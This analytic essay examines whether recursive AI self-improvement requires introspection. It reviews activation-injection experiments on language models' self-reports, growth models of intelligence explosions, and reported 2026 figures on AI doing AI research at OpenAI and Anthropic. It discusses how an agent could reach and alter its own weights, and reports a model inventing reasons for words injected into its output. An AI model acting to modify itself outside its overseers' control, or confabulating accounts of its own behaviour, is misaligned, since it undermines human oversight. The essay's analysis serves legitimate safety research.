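They also use Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible new version of a program, whether that version performs well enough. Their evaluator therefore assesses only a limited simulation. The program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine if its evaluator requires a proof and its modifier searches for one.

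More broadly, they conjecture that improvement stalls or decays below a threshold of self-modelling and can continue above it. The theorems don't establish this.

### Why they think current models fall short

Zhang and colleagues list four abilities that an introspective system would have, and judge from published experiments how far language models have them.

| Ability | Their judgement of current language models |
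|---|---|
| Building a model of its own processing | Partial |
| Running that model to predict its own behaviour | Weak |
| Comparing predictions with results to find errors | Unreliable |
| Changing itself to correct the errors | Shallow, and stops helping after a few rounds |

They call this "quasi-introspection", meaning self-knowledge that falls short of the complete access their theory describes. One reason they give is that a language model can't read its own weights. Meta's largest open model has 405 billion weights, which would fill a million-token context window 405,000 times even at one weight per token. An agent that rewrites its scaffold has only partial access by this standard, because the model inside the scaffold stays fixed.

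A single pass through such a network also performs a limited amount of computation, so it cannot run an open-ended simulation. A model can compute for longer by writing out its reasoning, but it is then processing its own text, not simulating its weights. Finally, a model that says it is unsure may only be reproducing how people write when they are unsure.

These are fair descriptions of a language model by itself, but a model with access to a computer can write a program to measure, copy or alter 405 billion weights without reading them all. Human researchers also use programs to work with weights.

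### A description somewhere in the loop

The theorem about stored descriptions requires a description of the system's structure, so it doesn't support the conclusion that a self-improving system must be able to predict its own behaviour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system needs a model of how it functions, including how it makes errors and how it would respond to changes. A quine has a complete description of its structure but no model of how it functions. Von Neumann's machine doesn't inspect itself either. Its copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and its constructor builds whatever the tape describes, whether or not that is the machine itself.

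So the argument may show only that a description of the system has to exist somewhere in the loop. A laboratory that trains language models already has one, since it stores the code, the weights and the logs of every training run. Somebody can give a model whichever of these files it needs to help build a better model. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system that gets its code from outside doesn't need the reflective structure, but they reply that such a system is not autonomous. That is true, but a runaway doesn't require that kind of autonomy. Laboratories have also built better networks without a good functional model of them, by training networks and testing the results.

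A system can build its successor without a description of itself. Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine described on its tape, including one more complicated than itself. In machine learning, the tape corresponds to a training recipe, which is far shorter than a description of the network it produces. People have written such recipes without a blueprint of the human brain.

Evolution is also a problem for the conjecture. Zhang and colleagues say that a system that changes blindly, as by random mutation, remains below the threshold, in the regime that von Neumann called degenerative. But earlier in the same paper they explain how random errors on the tape allow von Neumann's machines to evolve into more sophisticated ones. Bacteria had descriptions of themselves that they didn't understand, and some of their distant relatives evolved the ability to do mathematics. That took billions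 of years, so it is not a model for a fast runaway, but it shows that improvement can continue for a very long time without foresight.

The argument is more convincing for a system working alone. An agent running on a server without help needs access to its own weights to change them, and a company can prevent this by storing them where the agent can't reach them. If the weights and training code are on a disk the agent can read, the requirement is easy to meet. The agent can then make the same improvements whether we count the disk as part of it or as outside help. If the disk is part of the agent, the agent contains its own description, as von Neumann's machine contains its tape. If the disk is outside help, the agent isn't self-contained and the theorem doesn't apply.

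An agent on its own must also decide which changes to keep. It can do so by trial and error, testing each change on a copy of itself, but this may be slow. If one proposed change in a hundred helps and each test takes a day, it will find a useful change about every hundred days. A self-model that rejects nine-tenths of the useless changes and none of the useful ones would reduce the number of tests per success from 100 to about 11. A good self-model could therefore make the difference between slow and runaway improvement, especially where each test requires training a large network for months. But people or other machines with a good model of the agent could save it just as many tests.

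### Agents that manage their own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) make a related argument, without theorems, in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking or learning. Their example is an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows that she has good endurance but poor agility, so she plans her training accordingly, and she looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping. In their terms, she has metacognitive knowledge and uses it to plan what to learn and to evaluate her progress.

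In most self-improving AI systems, people choose the problems, the training method and the measure of success in advance. For example, STaR, a method from 2022, has a language model attempt problems and then trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer. Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition extrinsic when people make these decisions, and intrinsic when the agent makes them itself as it learns.

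They expect fixed arrangements to fail in two situations. The agent may move to a kind of task the arrangement wasn't designed for, such as when a method that relies on checking answers is used on a task without clear answers. Or the agent may outgrow the arrangement. A model that learns from its own judgement of its work will stop improving if its ability to produce solutions exceeds its ability to judge them. People then have to redesign the process.

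Their best example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It writes skills as small programs and saves them in a library, tracks what it can do, and chooses tasks that are new but within reach. It did better than versions that followed an expert's list of tasks. But its method for learning each skill was fixed, so it managed only part of its own learning.

This is decent evidence that letting an agent choose its own tasks can help. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic testing. They favour sharing the work between people and agents, because an agent left to do everything might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. That is hard to reconcile with the strong claim in their title, unless "require" means only that the agent must do some of the work.

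The argument also leaves open whether the learner itself must do the metacognition as humans become less involved. The athlete could leave much of the planning to her coach. Similarly, one AI system could study another's test results and decide what that system should learn next. The learner wouldn't need an accurate model of itself if the other system had one.

### What language models can report about themselves

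A system might still know things about itself that outsiders could not easily find out. Researchers have tested this in language models by changing something inside the network and asking the model about the change. These experiments concern self-models and cannot show whether the network has subjective experience.

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's, first released in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) worked with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. To find a pattern for the concept of bread, he recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

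An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and network layer. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to have noticed one.

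In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could overwhelm it, and after one of "vegetables" it answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

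In another test, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the matching concept into its activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having said it. The model apparently checks its output against a trace of what it had been about to say. This modest self-model is useful because it helps the model notice when somebody has tampered with its answers.

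Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Alibaba's Qwen model detected up to 53.9% of injections at its best layer and Meta's Llama up to 31.7%. But neither named the right concept more than about 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time. The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. If they had a vague sense of the content, their wrong guesses should be close to the right answer.

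People do something similar. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites experiments in which people failed to notice that somebody had switched the outcome of a choice they had just made.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting changes to their internal states. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with some concept. Models that had done well on the original test often classified these trials as injections, and they couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when "manipulated prompt" was offered as a separate answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything odd would explain the results, although they don't claim to have shown that models cannot introspect. Such a sensitivity would be nearly as useful to an improver as true introspection if it were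 accurate, but this one can't distinguish a fault in the network from a strange request.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later paper by researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, MIT and elsewhere, shows that the alarm is at least a real mechanism and traces it in Google's Gemma model. Some internal features respond to an injection and suppress other features that would make the model answer "no". Before post-training, Gemma claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Experiments on another model suggested that the ability to tell the difference comes from training on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers blocked activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that post-training also teaches models to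 deny having thoughts.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a task they could not pass just by answering yes. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model where it was. Three small models chose the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. However, Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. In one version of the task, Llama also named a place in 87% of the trials where nothing had been injected.

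A model may fail to report a state that affects its behaviour. The experiments in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected patterns that represent pain into a model. The patterns changed what the model did, and researchers could still detect them at the point where it formed its answer. The model could learn to name them without error, but without that training it rarely reported them more often than in matched control trials, and never by more than 2.2 percentage points. These results don't show whether the model felt pain.

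Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) found that leading models have some access to their own ways of responding that outsiders lack, although success on one task didn't simply carry over to others. The two most capable models Lindsey tested also did best, and better models have appeared since, so his success rates may be out of date.

In several of these experiments, though, researchers could learn more by examining the model than from its reports. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied noticing an injection, the odds of "yes" against "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Anyone reading the activations could have detected many of the injections that the models didn't report, so a laboratory has better ways to find out what is going on in its model than asking it.

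*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on whether improvement requires self-knowledge. The researchers trained a Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. The model learned each character's preferences, for instance about noise and price, only from examples of choices. The researchers then measured the correlation between the preferences revealed by the model's choices and those it reported when asked, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

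Early in training, the model's choices already matched the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its own choices poorly, at 0.25. With more training on choices alone, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues found signs that the learned preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce reports could presumably use them. So accurate self-knowledge can arise without being trained for, but here it came well after the skill. Smaller models given the same training learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their preferences accurately. The researchers could still work out those models' preferences from their choices.

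## What makes improvement compound

Knowing more about an AI model helps its makers improve it faster, but progress becomes a runaway only if each improvement also brings the next one sooner. In a simple economic model of when this happens, it makes no difference whether a system improves itself or another system.

### The condition for a runaway

Write *S* for the level of AI software, measured for instance by how much useful work it does with a fixed amount of computing power. Write *L* for the research labour that goes into improving it. Economists who study innovation usually assume that *S* grows at the proportional rate

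$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,L^{a}\,S^{-b},$$

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra labour helps. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *a* is 0.5, they make it only about 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If *b* is 0.5, the growth rate halves by the time *S* has quadrupled, unless more researchers join.

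If people do all the research and their number stays the same, growth slows whenever *b* is above zero. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that does twice as much work per computer is then like a research staff twice the size, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. In suitable units,

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{a-b}.$$

Growth accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if *b* is larger. Researchers often use the ratio *r* = *a*/*b*, which they call the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1.

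In this model *S* is the level of the best software in use. It doubles if an agent rewrites its own code and becomes twice as good, or if the agent trains a successor that is twice as good and is then deleted itself. Good's chain of machines, Yudkowsky's seed AI and a laboratory of people and fixed models all have to meet the same condition.

Each time *S* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2 to the power *a* − *b*. If *a* − *b* is 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. A first doubling of 6 months leads to a second of 5.2 months and a third of 4.5, and even an endless series of doublings takes a finite time:

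$$6\,(1 + 0.87 + 0.87^2 + \dots) = \frac{6}{1-0.87} \approx 46 \text{ months}.$$

If *a* − *b* is −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit. In the table, the first doubling always takes 6 months. Ten doublings multiply *S* by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million.

| *a* − *b* | Length of each doubling | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
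|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times the last | 35 months | 43 months |
| 0 | Same as the last | 5 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times the last | 10 years | 50 years |

Automation could also cause a large jump that doesn't compound. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model writes roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a person's research work. If AI systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. If *L* rose a thousandfold and *a* were 0.5, progress would immediately become about 32 times faster, even if *b* were larger than *a* and growth slowed afterwards.

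### The time each round takes

The limit of 46 months depends on doublings that eventually take almost no time. The fiftieth would take about five hours and the hundredth about 17 seconds. But people or machines have to design, build and test each new system before it can contribute to the next, so generation time probably has a minimum.

Suppose that each round of improvement doubles *S* and that no round can take less than a month. The first 13 rounds still take about 39 months, but every later round takes a full month. At month 46, when *S* would have become infinite without that limit, it has doubled only 20 times. A year later it has doubled 32 times. *S* grows exponentially and extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite.

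Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the general case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper of August 2026. Write *T*ₙ for the generation time of round *n* and *S*ₙ for the level of software after it. Ord proved that the growth curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which it rises to infinity, exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_n \to \infty.$$

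For *S* to have a vertical asymptote, the rounds must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The gains per round can shrink, as long as their total is unlimited. For example, suppose round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *S* by 2 to the power *S*. Each gain is much larger than the last, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so there is no asymptote. If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *S*, there is an asymptote, because the total time is finite and the gains still add up without limit.

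Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching an asymptote. Suppose each round takes a month and squares *S*, taking it from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. *S* eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. In models with continuous growth, such cases occupy a narrow band between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. Ord showed that they become the normal kind of faster-than-exponential growth when improvement comes in rounds whose length cannot shrink to zero.

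He thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly have several phases. Progress starts exponentially at the speed of human research. It becomes faster than exponential while AI shortens the generation time, then returns to exponential growth at a much higher rate once the generation time can fall no further. Eventually it levels off near some limit. Vinge never meant that anything becomes infinite, so his prediction doesn't require a vertical asymptote. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

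### Three loops with different delays

AI can contribute hardware as well as better software to the next AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better training methods. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for each loop after full automation. The last column gives how far each loop could raise "effective compute" before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts software efficiency gains as if they were extra computing power.

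| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times |

These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They are highest for the slowest loop because robots in that loop can build more robots and everything else a chip factory needs. Twice as many robots can then build twice as much, provided raw materials don't run short, so the return is about 1 before any technology improves. If the robots also improve their own designs a little, the return rises above 1.

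Forethought expects AI companies to automate the software loop first, since it is entirely digital and they already have the data on their own work. If that loop were too weak to accelerate, the others might compensate. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. None of the loops requires self-modification, and two of them improve a chip or a stock of chips rather than an AI system.

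### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate *r* for software by comparing how fast AI algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates from Ege Erdil and colleagues, from Forethought, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new one.

| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Estimate by |
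|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The evidence therefore suggests acceleration but does not establish it.

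Chan and colleagues used the more favourable figures, averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI research to get *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, if nothing else got in the way. If the doublings continued without limit, infinitely many would fit into about the next two months.

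An *a* of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas most models assume that researchers get in each other's way. If *a* were 1 and the ratio *r* stayed the same, the series would end after about 26 months instead of 19. Although the ratio alone determines whether growth accelerates, how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between the ratio's two terms.

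Chan and colleagues discuss other weaknesses in the data. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds, which may make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

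Tadepalli objects that the simple model treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

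A runaway then requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit the speed of the whole process. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Full automation isn't necessary, as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly enough.

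On Tadepalli's central estimates, capability easily meets its condition, with a return of 3.45, while efficiency barely does, with a return of 1.07. The efficiency return is so low because the efficiency of AI models has risen about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff of AI companies has grown almost as fast, about 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That share depends on the chosen ranges and on a model that leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it isn't the probability of a runaway.

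### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how this changes the growth condition if the computing power available for experiments stays fixed while AI labour grows.

If labour is a good substitute for experiments, perhaps because careful thought shows which experiments are unnecessary, the condition is still that *a* exceeds *b*. In an intermediate case, a given percentage increase in computing power or in labour always raises research effort by the same fixed percentage. Let *γ* be the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1. The condition becomes

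$$(1-\gamma)\,a > b.$$

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6. Then *a* − *b* is 0.2, and software would reach runaway growth within 46 months. If experiments have a weight of one half, the effective exponent on labour falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the difference becomes −0.2 and growth slows.

If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Runaway improvement would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause it.

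To see which case is realistic, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Economists measure such responses with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other. Their main estimate was 2.58, which would leave the original condition unchanged.

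They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient training methods wouldn't solve this, because they would also let companies train larger models, and the experiments would have to grow to match.

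The two analyses used the same 27 observations and gave opposite results. The data are also crude, since Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small networks, and an automated laboratory might look for better methods of extrapolation as one of its first projects.

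### Thorstad on diminishing returns and bottlenecks

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has justified the growth rates that runaway improvement would need. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents".

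Diminishing returns show that *b* is above zero, which the growth model already assumes. They don't show that *b* is larger than *a*. One of Thorstad's own examples illustrates the difference. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the power of chips every two years rose eighteenfold. That is about 4.2 doublings of effort, and the chips doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of output. Ideas became much harder to find, but the return was still far above 1. (The effort included money for equipment as well as researchers' time, so the return to thought alone was lower.)

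Thorstad has a better argument about how long such returns can last. A runaway has to continue through many orders of magnitude, but the evidence covers only a small part of that range. Chalmers, for instance, supported his proportionality thesis with the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, which comes from the beginning of computing. World population also grew faster than exponentially for a time, and under a model published in 1960 it would become infinite by 2026. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because of physical limits. It is still unclear whether *r* will stay above 1 long enough for systems to reach superhuman intelligence.

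He also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In general, if a fraction *p* becomes instantaneous, the greatest possible speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, reaching 100 when a hundredth of the original work is left and 1,000 when a thousandth is left. This is why Tadepalli's condition depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. But some of the remaining work, such as waiting for a long training run to finish or for lab cells to grow, may stay slow whoever does it.

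### How much intelligence an improvement buys

Thorstad's last main objection is that enormous gains in computing have brought only modest gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in the fifty years to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has come with roughly linear improvements in performance.

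Yudkowsky described an extreme version of this possibility in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Suppose an AI puts an amount of thought *w* into improving itself and gains only log *w*. If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(*w* + log *w*), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first gain is 6.908, the next is 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. He called this outcome an intelligence fizzle.

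He doubted that returns are so poor, because evolution did not seem to need exponentially more time for each advance in the human line. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this comparison was greatly oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about the returns an AI laboratory should expect, because natural selection works so differently from engineering.

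Whether performance has improved linearly also depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and nobody has established which is the better measure of intelligence. The growth model depends on how much a better system contributes to research, and a small gain on a test might double that contribution or add nothing to it.

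### Chollet's objection about surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet questioned whether a mind can be improved much in isolation. He argued that a person's intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools, other people and the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation, as well as a brain. In his view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon run into limits that it could not remove by thinking harder.

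This is a serious problem for a machine rewriting itself in isolation, but much less so for a laboratory, where software improves alongside the tests, data, tools and computers around it. In the growth model, surroundings that don't improve act like Whitfill and Wu's fixed supply of experiments. Whether they stop runaway improvement depends on how far better thinking can make up for them.

Whether improvement compounds probably depends on the subject. AI research gives quick feedback, because an agent can change a training program and see within hours whether it works better. An agent testing how a drug affects ageing has to wait for ageing to occur. Chan and colleagues therefore allow that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general. Runaway improvement confined to a few subjects would not meet Vinge's definition.

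In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by the skills it already has. By that standard, a system becomes more intelligent when it learns more from the same experience. It would also depend less on its surroundings, since it would need fewer examples and experiments.

### How self-modification could still matter

Yudkowsky's idea of reinvested intelligence was deliberately broad. It included an AI rewriting its code, writing an entirely new AI, building a better chip factory or earning money to rent more computers. So even in his account, runaway improvement depends on the size of the returns and doesn't have to come from self-modification.

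Self-modification could still make a runaway faster by shortening the generation time. Yudkowsky's nuclear example shows how large this effect can be. The reaction in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of its neutrons came from the delayed breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same multiplication of 1.0006 per generation, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

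An AI that changes its scaffold may need only seconds or hours for each round of improvement, while a laboratory that trains a new model from scratch needs months. If the laboratory improves its model by 50% every three months, an agent that retrains itself every night could keep up by improving about 0.45% a night. But the small gains would have to continue, and Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays fixed. The faster loop also doesn't require self-modification, since the laboratory could achieve the same generation time by retraining a copy of the model each night and switching to it in the morning.

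Self-modification might also raise the returns, because an agent that knew its own code unusually well might find improvements that no other system would. That would raise *a* or lower *b*. This effect would make self-modification necessary for a software runaway only if *r* were below 1 for systems that build successors and above 1 for systems that change themselves. Tadepalli's central estimate is so close to 1 that a small difference between the two kinds of system could matter. The table does not give separate estimates of *r* for each kind.

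## What laboratories that use AI to build AI have found

Estimates of the returns to AI research are based mostly on data from years when people did nearly all of the research. In 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures on research done partly by AI, and Anthropic let an outside group examine its internal data.

### Who does the work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives the most detailed account of who does what. It sorts the work of OpenAI's agents using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's staff had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them.

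In January 2026 OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more in every phase, including much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Several teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than the research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

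High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which can understate the role of planning, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence while the code for it may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also stated that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. People also step in during the work. They intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

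OpenAI describes no step at which a model changes its own weights. When an agent monitors a training run, the run changes another network's weights. The closest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues noted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI left this out of its 81-page technical description of the models.

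So recursive improvement without self-modification already exists. It closely resembles the process Drexler predicted in 2019, in which software takes over research tasks a few at a time. Luna only partly fits Good's chain of machines, because Good required each machine to design a better one and Luna was smaller than Sol. Recursive improvement can also continue at a steady speed for years, so its existence is no evidence of runaway improvement.

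### Code written by AI

According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic announced in May that Claude had written 80% of its merged code, the code engineers accept into the company's shared programs. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That amount was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to paste. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

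Anthropic said the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. A model may write more lines of code than a person would for the same job. When code becomes easy to produce, people also ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as a script for a chart that one person looks at once.

More code also doesn't guarantee that models improve faster. Experiments per experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. The forecasting firm FutureSearch notes that, according to its model card, Gemini 4 Argon did not reach Google DeepMind's warning levels for automating and accelerating machine-learning research.

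### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's own data suggest a large speed-up in its AI research and development. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to work at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

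METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before then.

| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
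| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The figure for all developers is lower. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier results might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included.

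METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic without AI's help would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

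Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. The bottleneck details would be the most useful to readers, because they bear on whether the speed-up can continue. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't verify that finding. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR wrote that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

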